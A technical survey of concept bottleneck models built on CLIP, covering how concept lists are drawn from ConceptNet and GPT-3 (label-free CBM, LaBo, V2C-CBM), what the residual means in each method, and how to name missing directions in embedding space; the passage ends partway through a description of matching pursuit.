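# Naming what a concept bottleneck misses: CLIP concept banks and language-model vocabularies

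## Concept bottlenecks, CLIP and the information a concept list misses

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores its input against a list of concepts, which are words or short phrases such as "striped" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Anyone who reads the scores can see why the model classified a photograph as a zebra. However, the model cannot use information that no concept on the list captures, and hardly any list captures everything a task needs. Since 2022, researchers have built methods that search for the missing information as a direction in the space where a neural network represents images, and then search for a word that fits that direction. Most of this work relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in one shared space, which makes it possible to compare a picture with a word.

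### Concepts first, then the class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name, although *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on organising concept scores, traces attribute-based classifiers of this kind back to 2009. One of the two tasks that Koh and colleagues tried was identifying birds, from 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A neural network $g$ turns a photograph $x$ into 112 concept scores, $c = g(x)$. A single linear layer then turns the scores into one total per species:

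$$s_y = b_y + \sum_j a_{yj}\,c_j$$

Here $a_{yj}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for species $y$, $b_y$ is a constant, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. For a photograph of a crow, a high score for "black wing" times a large positive weight raises the crow's total, and a person can read that product directly from the layer. The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat. The best CBM misclassified 19.9% of the test photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network that did not use the concepts.

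Because the photograph affects the answer only through the scores, a person can change the answer by correcting a score, which is called an intervention. If the network scores a black wing as red, a birdwatcher can overwrite the scores for wing colour, and the linear layer then recomputes the totals. The scores in the bird model are unbounded numbers, so Koh and colleagues set a corrected score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the bird had the attribute, and to the 5th percentile if it did not. In their other task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

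### Scoring concepts without labels

A model like this needs training images labeled for every concept, so a list of $m$ concepts multiplies the annotation work by $m$, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters*. CLIP removes most of that work. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each outputs an embedding, a vector with $d$ entries. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in their case) and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training adjusts both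 encoders to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones.

After enough training steps, a photograph of a zebra should lie closer in angle to the text "a photo of a zebra" than to "a photo of a bus". The model can then classify images without further training by embedding the class names and picking the one most similar to the image. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder in this role as a generator of weights for a linear classifier, and the texts need not be class names. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) embedded concepts instead, so the text embedding of "stripes" became a detector for stripes.

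Let $f$ be the embedding of an image and $w_i$ the text embedding of concept $i$, scaled to length one. Stack the $w_i$ as the rows of a matrix $W$. The concept scores are then

$$c = Wf, \qquad c_i = w_i \cdot f = \|f\|\cos(w_i, f)$$

Each $c_i$ measures how far the image embedding extends in the direction of the word. If $f$ also has length one, $c_i$ is the cosine similarity, or CLIP score, of that image and that concept. Nobody has to label images by concept, for example as striped or not striped. Only the task labels are used, to train the linear layer from $c$ to the classes.

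A concept's CLIP scores are useful for how they vary from image to image. The scores are not probabilities, and their absolute size means little. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, found that image and text embeddings lie in two separate cones, so an image and a text tend to have a similarity nearer to zero than two images or two texts do. This offset is called the modality gap. Res-CBM, the model in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), learns missing directions and then names them. It rescales each concept's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which removes any constant offset. Vocabulary is a harder problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP dependable for everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns" but less so for specialist ones such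 as "blue whitish veils", a sign of melanoma. CLIP has nonetheless become the predominant base for CBMs, according to *CHOQOLATE*.

### Televisions and computers

The supplement to *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* gives a small example of an incomplete concept list. With two concepts, "black" and "furry", a model can separate polar bears (furry, not black), brown bears (furry and, for the sake of the example, black), computers (black, not furry) and air conditioners (neither). If televisions are added, the model can't tell them from computers, because both are black and not furry and so get the same scores, whatever the weights. Two yes-or-no concepts have only four combinations, so a fifth class needs a third concept. The supplement proposes "Internet", which a computer has and a television does not.

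Real CLIP scores are graded, and televisions might score slightly lower on "furry" than computers. A linear layer could use this difference to separate the two classes, but the "furry" score would then carry information unrelated to fur, a problem called leakage.

Intervention, which corrects the model's concept values, cannot make up for a concept missing from the list. Skirzyński and colleagues showed this with pictures of cartoon robots, whose type depended on their body parts under a rule the researchers set. The rule took into account whether the feet were pointy or flat, but the concept list instead named six foot shapes from the training images, and 40% of the test robots had a shape that was not among the six. With every listed concept corrected to its true value, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. A model whose list included whether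 the feet were pointy or flat reached 91% and 93% on the same two groups.

### Completeness and the linear probe

Completeness is the degree to which the concepts alone allow the accuracy that the full embedding allows. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a ratio. They take the best accuracy obtainable from the concept scores and the accuracy of the full model, and subtract from both the accuracy $a_r$ of random guessing:

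$$\eta = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{concepts}} - a_r}{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{full}} - a_r}$$

A completeness of 1 means the concepts suffice, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. Completeness need not rise steadily as the list grows. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a class that depends on whether an odd number of $m$ independent coin flips came up heads. Someone who knows all but one of the flips still guesses right only half the time, so completeness stays at zero until the list includes all $m$ flips.

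For a CBM on CLIP features, the natural full model is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on $f$. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced such probes to study what a network's layers contain. If $A$ is the matrix of weights in a CBM's class layer, the CBM computes $A(Wf) = (AW)f$. This is also a linear classifier on $f$, but its weights for each class must be a combination of the text embeddings in $W$. The probe works as a ceiling because it doesn't have this restriction, so it can fit the training data at least as well as the CBM.

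Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The probe reached 70.1% accuracy. A bank of 170 concepts, with vectors learned from labelled example images, reached 52.0%, and a bank of 527 concepts with CLIP text embeddings reached 60.0%. Chance accuracy is 1%, so completeness is about 0.74 for the first bank and 0.85 for the second.

The ceiling applies when training data is plentiful, and even then Radford and colleagues call it only a rough upper bound. When Shang and colleagues trained on one to eight labelled images per class, their bottleneck beat the probe on datasets of common objects, which they attribute to the human knowledge in the concepts. A CBM can also reach the ceiling without good concepts. If the list holds $d$ concepts whose embeddings are linearly independent, the class layer can undo the multiplication by $W$ and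 recover $f$ in full, whatever the words mean. Shang and colleagues give this as a reason to keep lists shorter than $d$. A few hundred or a thousand words picked at random from a dictionary could in principle score as complete.

### Four meanings of "residual"

Researchers call whatever the concepts fail to explain the residual, but they compute it on four different objects.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues mean the error that remains in the predictions. They train the concept model, freeze it, and fit a second linear layer $r$ on the full embedding to make up the difference:

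$$\hat{y} = AWf + r(f)$$

On CIFAR-100 this prediction residual, a layer with no named concepts, lifted the 527-concept model from 60.0% to 69.1%, close to the probe's accuracy. Koh and colleagues had already warned that when a person corrects a concept, such a side channel may still carry the uncorrected version. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, add that in the extreme a model can bypass its concepts and rely entirely on the side channel. One recent response, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), keeps the unnamed channel but models it jointly with the concepts, so that correcting a concept also shifts the residual.

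Res-CBM has learned vectors in place of the layer $r$. Shang and colleagues stack them in a matrix $U$, and they act as extra rows of $W$ that have no words attached:

$$\hat{y} = AWf + BUf$$

There were 10 of these residual vectors for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100, and the matrix $B$ holds their class weights. All classes share the vectors, as they share concepts, and the vectors have the same dimension as text embeddings, so each can be matched to its nearest word. However, predictions depend on $B$ and $U$ only through their product $BU$. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $U$ with $MU$ and $B$ with $BM^{-1}$ leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the individual directions. The directions that training arrives at, and therefore their nearest words, depend partly on the random starting values and on the penalty that keeps the class weights small.

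Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, begin with a finished classifier whose image features they have aligned with CLIP's space. Their method, OpenCBM, approximates the weight vector $v_k$ of each class $k$ by a sum of text embeddings $t_i$ with coefficients $\alpha_{ki}$, and names what is left:

$$R_k = v_k - \sum_i \alpha_{ki}\,t_i$$

The score of class $k$ is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions plus $f \cdot R_k$, where $R_k$ is this weight residual. If $R_k$ is small, dropping it will therefore barely change the scores. A large $R_k$ is weaker evidence that dropping it would reduce accuracy, because part of it may point in directions along which the images hardly differ, and any part that is the same for all classes cannot change which class scores highest.

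The embedding residual involves no task at all. In SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues rebuild a centred image embedding $z$ from a vocabulary of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases. The columns of $C$ are the embeddings of the vocabulary, the weights in $u$ are non-negative and almost all zero, and the remainder is

$$e = z - Cu$$

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, proved a bound that connects this residual to predictions. Replacing the embedding with its reconstruction changes the model's outputs by at most $L$ times the reconstruction error, where $L$ limits how steeply the outputs can change with the embedding. But a large embedding residual can accompany a small prediction residual. SpLiCE's reconstructed embeddings were often no closer to the originals, by cosine similarity, than those from a dictionary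 of random vectors, yet they kept most of CLIP's accuracy at matching images to class names. Bhalla and colleagues believe the lost part is mostly meaningless noise. Whatever the reason, a method that names the largest part of $e$ may well name something the classifier doesn't use.

### Recovering accuracy and getting the name right

Any method that names a residual can be judged by whether adding the named concept to the list recovers accuracy and by whether the name describes what the direction responds to. Meeting one criterion does not guarantee meeting the other. Accuracy can rise even when the name is wrong, because almost any new word gives the class layer one more direction to work with. A correct name can also recover very little accuracy if CLIP's text embedding for the word points some way off from the direction needed for the images.

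In the television example, the concept "Internet" could improve the classifier even though photographs do not show an internet connection. A direction in CLIP space that separates computers from televisions may well respond to keyboards and desks, and "Internet" could lie close to it because captions mention the internet alongside such things. But if a person then correctly changed "Internet" to "present" for a television with a network connection, the change would push the model towards predicting "computer".

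## 2022 to 2023: concept lists from knowledge graphs and language models

Once CLIP could score any phrase, the hard part of building a CBM was choosing the phrases. In 2022 and 2023, researchers took them from a knowledge graph, which is a database of terms joined by labelled links, and from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The accuracies they reported are out of date, since both the language model and the image encoders are old. They are still useful for comparing the lists because several of the experiments used the same version of CLIP.

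### ConceptNet as a vocabulary

The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues adds the bottleneck to a network that has already been trained. They built the concept list from ConceptNet, an open knowledge graph of everyday terms. They looked up each class name and kept every term joined to it by one of five relations: *hasA*, *isA*, *partOf*, *HasProperty* and *MadeOf*. For example, "cat" gives "whiskers" and "sharp claws", and "dog" gives "animal" and "canine". Across all classes, this gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 527 for CIFAR-100.

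With CLIP, the vector $w_i$ of a concept is again the text embedding of the term. For other networks, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate 50 images that show the concept from 50 that do not, and took the direction at right angles to its boundary. The concept score is the dot product $w_i \cdot f$ as before, divided by $\|w_i\|^2$ in case the vector does not have length one. With $m$ concepts and $K$ classes, training of the class layer $A$ minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the weights:

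$$\frac{\lambda}{mK}\left(0.99\,\|A\|_1 + 0.01\,\|A\|_2^2\right)$$

Nearly all of the penalty is on the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero and leaves fewer for a person to read.

On CIFAR-10, the ConceptNet model reached 83.3%, against 88.8% for a linear probe on the same embedding. The gap on CIFAR-100 was about ten points. A short list can do much better when experts have already identified the relevant concepts. With eight concepts that dermatologists use, such as "irregular streaks", a post-hoc CBM separated malignant from benign skin lesions almost as well as the original network (0.947 against 0.963 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The vectors for those concepts came from labelled images, not from ConceptNet.

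ConceptNet works only for classes that have an entry. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) tried it on five datasets in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* and had to split multi-word class names, so "great white shark" contributed the neighbours of "great", "white" and "shark". For most datasets, accuracy with the ConceptNet lists was still within about 1.5 points of accuracy with lists written by GPT-3. For the 200 bird species, with names like "groove-billed ani", it was 2.2%, compared with 74.3% for GPT-3's list. Following the links further doesn't help much either. When Shang and colleagues followed them three steps from each class name instead of one, the CIFAR-10 list grew from 175 to 1,058 concepts and accuracy rose from 80.4% to 82.1%.

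### PCBM-h: a second layer for what the concepts get wrong

Yuksekgonul and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap with a hybrid model, PCBM-h, which adds the prediction residual described in the previous section. With the class layer $A$ already trained and frozen, they fit the second layer, $r(f) = Qf + q$. Writing $n$ for the training images, $y_n$ for their classes and $\mathcal{L}$ for the classification loss, the second step solves

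$$\min_{Q,\,q}\ \sum_n \mathcal{L}\big(Ac_n + b + Qf_n + q,\ \ y_n\big)$$

with a small penalty on $Q$. Since $A$ does not move in this step, the weight of "whiskers" for "cat" is the same in both models, and dropping $r$ gives back the original CBM. On CIFAR-10 the hybrid reached 87.4%, within a point and a half of the probe.

The improvement comes from weights that are not tied to named concepts. $Q$ has one row per class and one column per dimension of the embedding. For CIFAR-100, it has 100 × 1,024 weights, about twice as many as the 100 × 527 in the concept layer. The loss does not push any row of $Q$ towards the text embedding of a word. Each row also combines everything the list lacks for one class, so several missing concepts merge into a single direction.

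$Q$ acts on the whole embedding, including the directions that the list already covers, so it can undo some of the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty imposed on $A$. It is therefore not a pure record of missing concepts, and the word nearest to one of its rows may already be in the list.

Correcting a concept does not change this layer's output, $Qf + q$, because it depends only on the image. If a person changes the concept scores from $c$ to $c'$, the class totals change by only $A(c' - c)$. Suppose that most training photographs of keyboards also showed a cat. A cat in an image might then add 2 to the total for "keyboard" through the concept layer and another 1 through $Q$. Setting the cat score to zero would remove only the 2.

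Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a similar experiment. In ten scenarios, the training images of one class shared an irrelevant concept that was absent at test time, such as tables photographed with dogs in training and with cats in the test. They set the weight of that concept to zero for the class and rescaled the other weights. This raised test accuracy by 9.3 points in the plain post-hoc CBM but by only 5.8 in PCBM-h, and they attribute the difference to information about the concept that stayed in the residual. In a second study, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove from models with CLIP text concepts, and the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 and 9.4 points. How much of a concept remains in the residual evidently varies from case to case, and the concept scores don't show the amount.

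In the models with 170 labelled concepts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual layer changed predictions mainly where the concept layer was unsure, and that the changes corrected mistakes. This unnamed layer therefore has the most influence on the images that the named concepts cannot explain.

### Label-free CBM: three prompts and five filters

The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues has no unnamed layer and relies instead on a longer concept list, which GPT-3 generates from three prompts. One is "List the most important features for recognizing something as a" followed by the class name. The other two have GPT-3 list things commonly seen around the class and the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt contains two worked examples, and Oikarinen and colleagues run it twice and pool the results. For "scuba diver", the features prompt produced "a wet suit", "flippers"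 and "a diving tank", among others.

The pooled list is large and untidy, and five filters cut it down. Oikarinen and colleagues give every deletion for one CIFAR-10 list, which began with 177 phrases:

| Filter | Deletes a phrase if | Examples deleted | Phrases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" | 174 |
| Similarity to a class name | cosine similarity exceeds 0.85 | "a car", "vehicle", "animal" | 164 |
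| Similarity to another concept | cosine similarity exceeds 0.9 | "4 wheels", "a gasoline station" | 154 |
| Presence in the training images | its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Fit after projection | the learned score matches CLIP's below 0.45 | "a wheel", "a bed" | 142 |

The two similarity filters average the scores from two text encoders, CLIP's own and a general sentence encoder. Only the cutoff for a concept's presence in the images varies with the dataset, from 0.25 for the small CIFAR photographs to 0.28 for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the values largely by trial and error.

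The last filter depends on how the model computes its concept scores. Post-hoc CBMs can use text embeddings directly only when the image encoder is CLIP's. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to use any network, so they train a new linear layer on that network's features, with one output per concept, to imitate CLIP. Take one concept, and let $p$ hold its CLIP scores on all training images and $q$ the outputs of the new layer on the same images. After rescaling both to mean zero and standard deviation one, training maximises the cosine similarity of their cubes:

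$$\mathrm{sim}(p, q) = \frac{\bar{q}^{\,3} \cdot \bar{p}^{\,3}}{\|\bar{q}^{\,3}\|\;\|\bar{p}^{\,3}\|}$$

The cube applies to each entry separately. It keeps the sign and gives far more weight to the images on which the concept is strongest. An image three standard deviations above the mean in both vectors adds 729 to the numerator, and an image one standard deviation above adds 1. Without the cube, they would add 9 and 1. After training, Oikarinen and colleagues measure the similarity on held-out images and delete every concept that scores below 0.45.

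The class layer comes last. A penalty like the one in the post-hoc CBM reduces it to 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. A reader can then list all the evidence for a class, although 30 phrases is still a long explanation.

The class "automobile" shows what the filters do. Oikarinen and colleagues pool the phrases for all ten classes, but those about cars are easy to pick out. The filters remove "a car", "car", "cars" and "vehicle" because they are too close to the class name. They remove "4 wheels" as a duplicate of "four wheels", "a street" as a duplicate of "a road", and "a gasoline station" as a duplicate of "a gas station". They also remove "a mechanic", "passengers" and "several seats inside" because none of these has a high enough CLIP score on any training image. "A wheel" passes these filters but is removed at the projection step. In the finished model, "four wheels" and "a steering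 wheel" have the largest weights for "automobile". In a model trained without filters, the largest weights are for "cars", "car" and "a car", which explain nothing, and "a bed" has a small positive weight.

The filters make the explanation much better but lower accuracy very slightly, from 86.6% with none of them to 86.3% with all five. Oikarinen and colleagues expected this, since they designed the filters for readability and to save computation. Some deletions look odd for the task. The third prompt is meant to collect broader categories, yet the filters remove "animal" because its embedding is too close to that of "dog". Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals and the other four are vehicles, so "animal" would split the classes cleanly into two groups. Other concepts in the list evidently supply that distinction.

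Label-free CBM was the first CBM to work at ImageNet scale. With 4,505 concepts it reached 72.0% accuracy, against 76.1% for the original network and 74.4% for the same network with an equally sparse class layer. On CIFAR-100 it reached 65.1%, five points below the probe. To check the names, Oikarinen and colleagues showed paid raters the ten highest-scoring images for each ImageNet concept, and the raters agreed that the name fitted in 76% of their ratings. Four of the authors also rated a sample without knowing which model each item came from, and they were somewhat stricter.

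The list also depends partly on chance. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write the ImageNet list again, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, but the concepts and weights behind the prediction for a given photograph could be quite different.

### LaBo: choosing fifty phrases per class

LaBo, short for "language model guided concept bottleneck", starts with far more text and selects from it more carefully. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, using five prompts about its overall look, appearance, colour, pattern and shape. A smaller language model, T5, then split the sentences into phrases, so "The hen is brown and has a white chest" became "brown" and "white chest". A final pass removed class names. It deleted "a cake made of carrot" because the phrase contains every word of "carrot cake", and it changed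 "leaves of the orange dahlia" to "leaves of the flower".

This leaves a set $S_y$ of candidate phrases for each class $y$, from which LaBo picks a subset $C_y$ of 50. Yang and colleagues score a subset by

$$F(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) \;+\; \beta \sum_{s \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \cos(t_s, t_c)$$

where $t_s$ and $t_c$ are the text embeddings of phrases $s$ and $c$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two sums.

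The first sum rewards discriminability, which means that a phrase fits few classes. To compute it, Yang and colleagues average the phrase's similarity to the training images of each class and divide by the total over all classes, which gives shares $p_k$ that add up to one. Then

$$D(c) = \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

$D$ is zero if one class has the entire share, and it reaches its lowest value, $-\log K$, if all $K$ classes have equal shares. In practice, CLIP similarities differ little between classes, so $D$ varies over a narrow range. For example, a phrase with an average similarity of 0.28 to one class and 0.20 to each of three others has a $D$ of about −1.375, compared with −1.386 for a phrase that fits all four equally. Such small differences can decide the ranking only if $\alpha$ is large enough. Yang and colleagues tune the two weights separately for each dataset.

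The second sum rewards coverage, which means that every candidate phrase should have something similar in the chosen subset. If "white chest" is already in the subset, "pale breast" adds almost nothing, whereas "red comb" adds more because it covers a group of phrases that had no close match. This makes the score submodular, which means that a phrase never adds more to a subset than it would to a smaller subset contained in it. A greedy procedure adds the phrase that raises the score most and repeats until it has 50. As long as adding a phrase never lowers the score, the result scores within a constant factor of the best possible subset.

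LaBo computes concept scores as dot products of CLIP embeddings, without training them. It trains a matrix of weights between classes and concepts, which a softmax makes positive and normalises. No phrase can therefore count directly against a class, as "not a tail" can in a label-free CBM. Each weight starts higher if GPT-3 wrote the phrase for that class, which helps a lot when there are few training images.

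Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo reached 63.4% with one training image per class, against 51.7% for the probe. With all the training data the order reversed, at 85.7% and 87.4%. The CIFAR results allow a comparison with the earlier lists, since all of these models used the same CLIP image encoder:

| Model | Concepts (CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM with ConceptNet | 206 / 527 | 83.3% | 60.0% |
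| PCBM-h with ConceptNet | 206 / 527, plus unnamed layer | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 128 / 824 | 86.4% | 65.1% |
| LaBo (50 per class) | 500 / 5,000 | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| Linear probe | none | 88.8% | 70.1% |

Yang and colleagues report that LaBo beats ConceptNet by 13.1 points on CIFAR-100, but the 56.0% they quote for ConceptNet comes from a workshop version of the post-hoc CBM paper. The full version reports 60.0%, which reduces the lead to 9.1 points.

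Much of that lead probably comes from the length of the list. Its 5,000 phrases far outnumber the embedding's 1,024 dimensions. A list with more phrases than dimensions can score well whatever its words mean, although LaBo's positive weights limit this somewhat. When Shang and colleagues gave both lists the same ordinary class layer, 2,000 LaBo phrases did no better on CIFAR-100 than 892 label-free ones (67.4% and 67.5%).

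Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in their own comparisons. Choosing GPT-3's phrases at random instead of selecting them carefully lowered accuracy by 3.8 points with one training image per class, but by only 0.65 points with the full training data. Replacing the largest GPT-3 model with one about a sixty-fifth of its size lowered ImageNet accuracy from 51.1% to 43.1% with one image per class, but by only 0.01 points with all the training images. Good phrases and careful selection help compensate for scarce training data, but they hardly affect accuracy when data is plentiful.

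Selecting phrases by the submodular score raised accuracy but had a mixed effect on how reliable the names were. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten images with the highest CLIP score for a phrase and asked which ones the phrase described. Across the 11 datasets, annotators chose 14.1% of the images for selected phrases and 22.5% for phrases drawn at random. Selection did improve this measure on ImageNet, and the blurry CIFAR images made the task harder. Yang and colleagues suggest that the score favours specific phrases, which CLIP has more trouble matching to images.

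Some results are plainly wrong. One of the three phrases with the largest weights for "horse" in CIFAR-10 was "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which GPT-3 presumably wrote about trucks. This can happen because the selection step chooses phrases for each class separately, but the weight matrix connects every class to every phrase, and training can raise any of those weights.

### V2C-CBM: a vocabulary filtered by images

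GPT-3 also wrote phrases that no photograph could show, such as the scientific name of a flower. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to these in *V2C-CBM* ("vision-to-concept"), a later variant. They also object to phrases that combine several attributes, because a reader can't tell which attribute the model used. Instead of using a language model, they start from a fixed vocabulary of the most common English words. They add adjective-noun pairs, such as "white fur", and longer phrases that begin with a relation such as "made of". They remove anything that contains a class name.

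Images then cut the vocabulary down. From 200,000 unlabelled photographs, He and colleagues pick out those closest to each class name in CLIP space, find the five best-matching phrases for each photograph, and keep the 500 phrases that come up most often for each class. Next they turn to the training images of the task itself and match each one to its nearest phrases by Euclidean distance. For embeddings of length one,

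$$\|f - t\|^2 = 2 - 2\,f \cdot t$$

so the nearest phrase is simply the one with the highest CLIP score. The 50 most frequent phrases for each class form the bottleneck, and the class layer works as in LaBo.

The phrases are short and mostly visual. For "ice bear", the top three are "white bear", "white animal" and "white enclosure", whereas LaBo gives "very important bear". "White bear" and "white animal" mean nearly the same thing, because counting frequencies doesn't prevent overlap, and "white enclosure" describes a zoo setting. With full training data, V2C-CBM averaged 85.6% over the test datasets, slightly above LaBo's 85.2% and below the probe's 86.9%. With one image per class, it scored 57.8%, well below LaBo's 63.0%, because a single photograph may not show the features that matter.

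He and colleagues also removed every word that could describe food from the vocabulary and retrained the model on a dataset of 101 dishes. Accuracy fell from 58.6% to 29.7% with one image per class, but only from 92.8% to 86.3% with the full training data. Some of the remaining words may fit a plate or a table, but they seem unlikely to name the differences between 101 dishes. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the names are right. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) later found in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that even random projections can be competitive.

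### Generate first, delete afterwards

Label-free CBM, LaBo and V2C-CBM all begin with a large set of candidates and reduce it. Shang and colleagues call such methods decremental and object that the initial set may be too small and that filtering without information from the dataset may remove something important. The second objection is too broad, because Label-free CBM checks its phrases against the training images, LaBo's discriminability score also uses the class labels, and V2C-CBM draws its final list from the images. But none of them uses the errors that a model with the current list still makes.

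LaBo, which has the most elaborate selection rule, shows why this matters. If the televisions and computers of the previous section are two of 100 classes, a phrase such as "a black screen" that fits those two equally, and no others, has a $D$ of $-\log 2$, or about −0.7. A phrase that fits all 100 classes equally has a $D$ of about −4.6. "A black screen" therefore scores well for both classes, as would any number of similar phrases, although none of them helps to tell a television from a computer. The coverage term cannot correct this because it compares phrases with other phrases, so it cannot detect a distinction that is missing from GPT-3's output.

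A score that did depend on the errors would be easy to compute. Train the class layer on the current list, without a penalty. Let $p_{nk}$ be the probability that it gives class $k$ for image $n$, and let $y_{nk}$ be 1 if that is the true class and 0 otherwise. For a candidate concept with text embedding $t$, the sum

$$g_k(t) = \sum_n (y_{nk} - p_{nk})\,(t \cdot f_n)$$

measures how closely the candidate's scores follow the remaining errors for class $k$. If $g_k(t)$ is zero for every class, adding the candidate cannot reduce the training loss at all, because the loss is a convex function of the class weights. "A black screen" would get a value near zero once a similar phrase was on the list, while a phrase that separated televisions from computers would get a large one. By October 2026 there were methods that select concepts by what the current model fails to explain. Stammer, Rao and colleagues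 (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, present one and use label-free CBM, with its large and static vocabulary, as a baseline.

Oikarinen and colleagues sorted their ImageNet model's mistakes into four types by cause. One was the lack of a sufficient concept in their list, as when the model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider. They did not pursue these cases, because adding a concept would mean retraining both the projection and the class layer. They also doubted that a word would always be available, since two species of snake may differ only in fine patterns that are hard to describe.

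## 2023 to 2024: describing a direction in CLIP space with words

Oikarinen and colleagues doubted that every missing concept has a name. If the missing information is a vector in CLIP space, a program can still search for a name by comparing the vector with the embedding of every phrase in a large vocabulary, called the candidate bank. Researchers developed the methods below mostly to explain CLIP, not to extend a concept list, but naming a missing concept takes the same two operations. The first scores phrases against a vector, and the second removes from the vector the part that a chosen phrase explains.

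### The nearest text

The simplest rule names a direction $v$ after the text with the highest CLIP score:

$$\mathrm{name}(v) = \arg\max_i\ \frac{v \cdot t_i}{\|v\|\,\|t_i\|}$$

Here $t_i$ is the text embedding of phrase $i$ in the candidate bank. The rule needs no training and works well if the bank has a phrase for exactly what $v$ represents. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that stands for a red apple when the bank has "red" and "apple" but no phrase for both. The rule then returns one word and loses the other. Reading further down the ranking may not help, because near-synonyms such as "apples" tend to fill the next places. When Gentile and colleagues rebuilt directions inside CLIP from their nearest texts, the match was poor, and using 50 texts instead of 5 hardly improved it.

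Two more faults come from where CLIP places its embeddings. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the image embeddings and $\nu$ the mean of the text embeddings. Write an image embedding as $f = \mu + \delta$ and a text embedding as $t_i = \nu + \tau_i$. Then

$$f \cdot t_i = (\mu \cdot \nu + \delta \cdot \nu) + \mu \cdot \tau_i + \delta \cdot \tau_i$$

The bracketed part reflects the modality gap. It is the same for every text, so it shifts all of an image's scores up or down together. The term $\mu \cdot \tau_i$ varies with the text but not the image, and it raises the scores of phrases that fit photographs in general. Only $\delta \cdot \tau_i$ depends on what is particular to both the image and the text.

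Bhalla and colleagues remove the unwanted terms in SpLiCE by subtracting $\mu$ from every image embedding and $\nu$ from every text embedding, then scaling the results back to length one. In a set of captioned photographs, this mean-centring brought the average similarity of two images or two captions from about 0.3 to zero, level with that of an image and a caption. To check what the subtraction discards, they described $\mu$ itself with words from their vocabulary and got "closeup", "flickr" and "posed", the kind of generic phrases that have the head start. If $v$ is already a difference between image embeddings, such as the direction from televisions to computers, $\mu$ has cancelled out and there is no head start to correct.

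A different correction subtracts the score of an empty prompt. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used it to label the components of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For each component they average the embeddings of the images that activate it most, giving $\bar{x}$, and score a label $t$ by

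$$s(t) = \cos(\bar{x}, t) - \cos(\bar{x}, t_{\mathrm{empty}})$$

The subtracted number is the same for every label, so it can't change which label scores highest, and "flickr" keeps its advantage. The subtraction does give the score a meaningful zero, because a negative $s$ means that an empty string fits the images better than the label does. The nearest-text rule has no such threshold and always returns a word, however poor the match. Dreyer and colleagues flag components that matter for a prediction but match the expected labels poorly.

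### Matching pursuit and its orthogonal form

Neither correction deals with near-synonyms. Matching pursuit, a greedy procedure from the early 1990s, handles them by subtracting each chosen text's component from the direction $v$ before choosing the next text. It starts with the residual $r = v$, finds the unit-length text embedding $t_j$ with the largest $|r \cdot t_j|$, replaces $r$ with $r - (r \cdot t_j)\,t_j$, and repeats.

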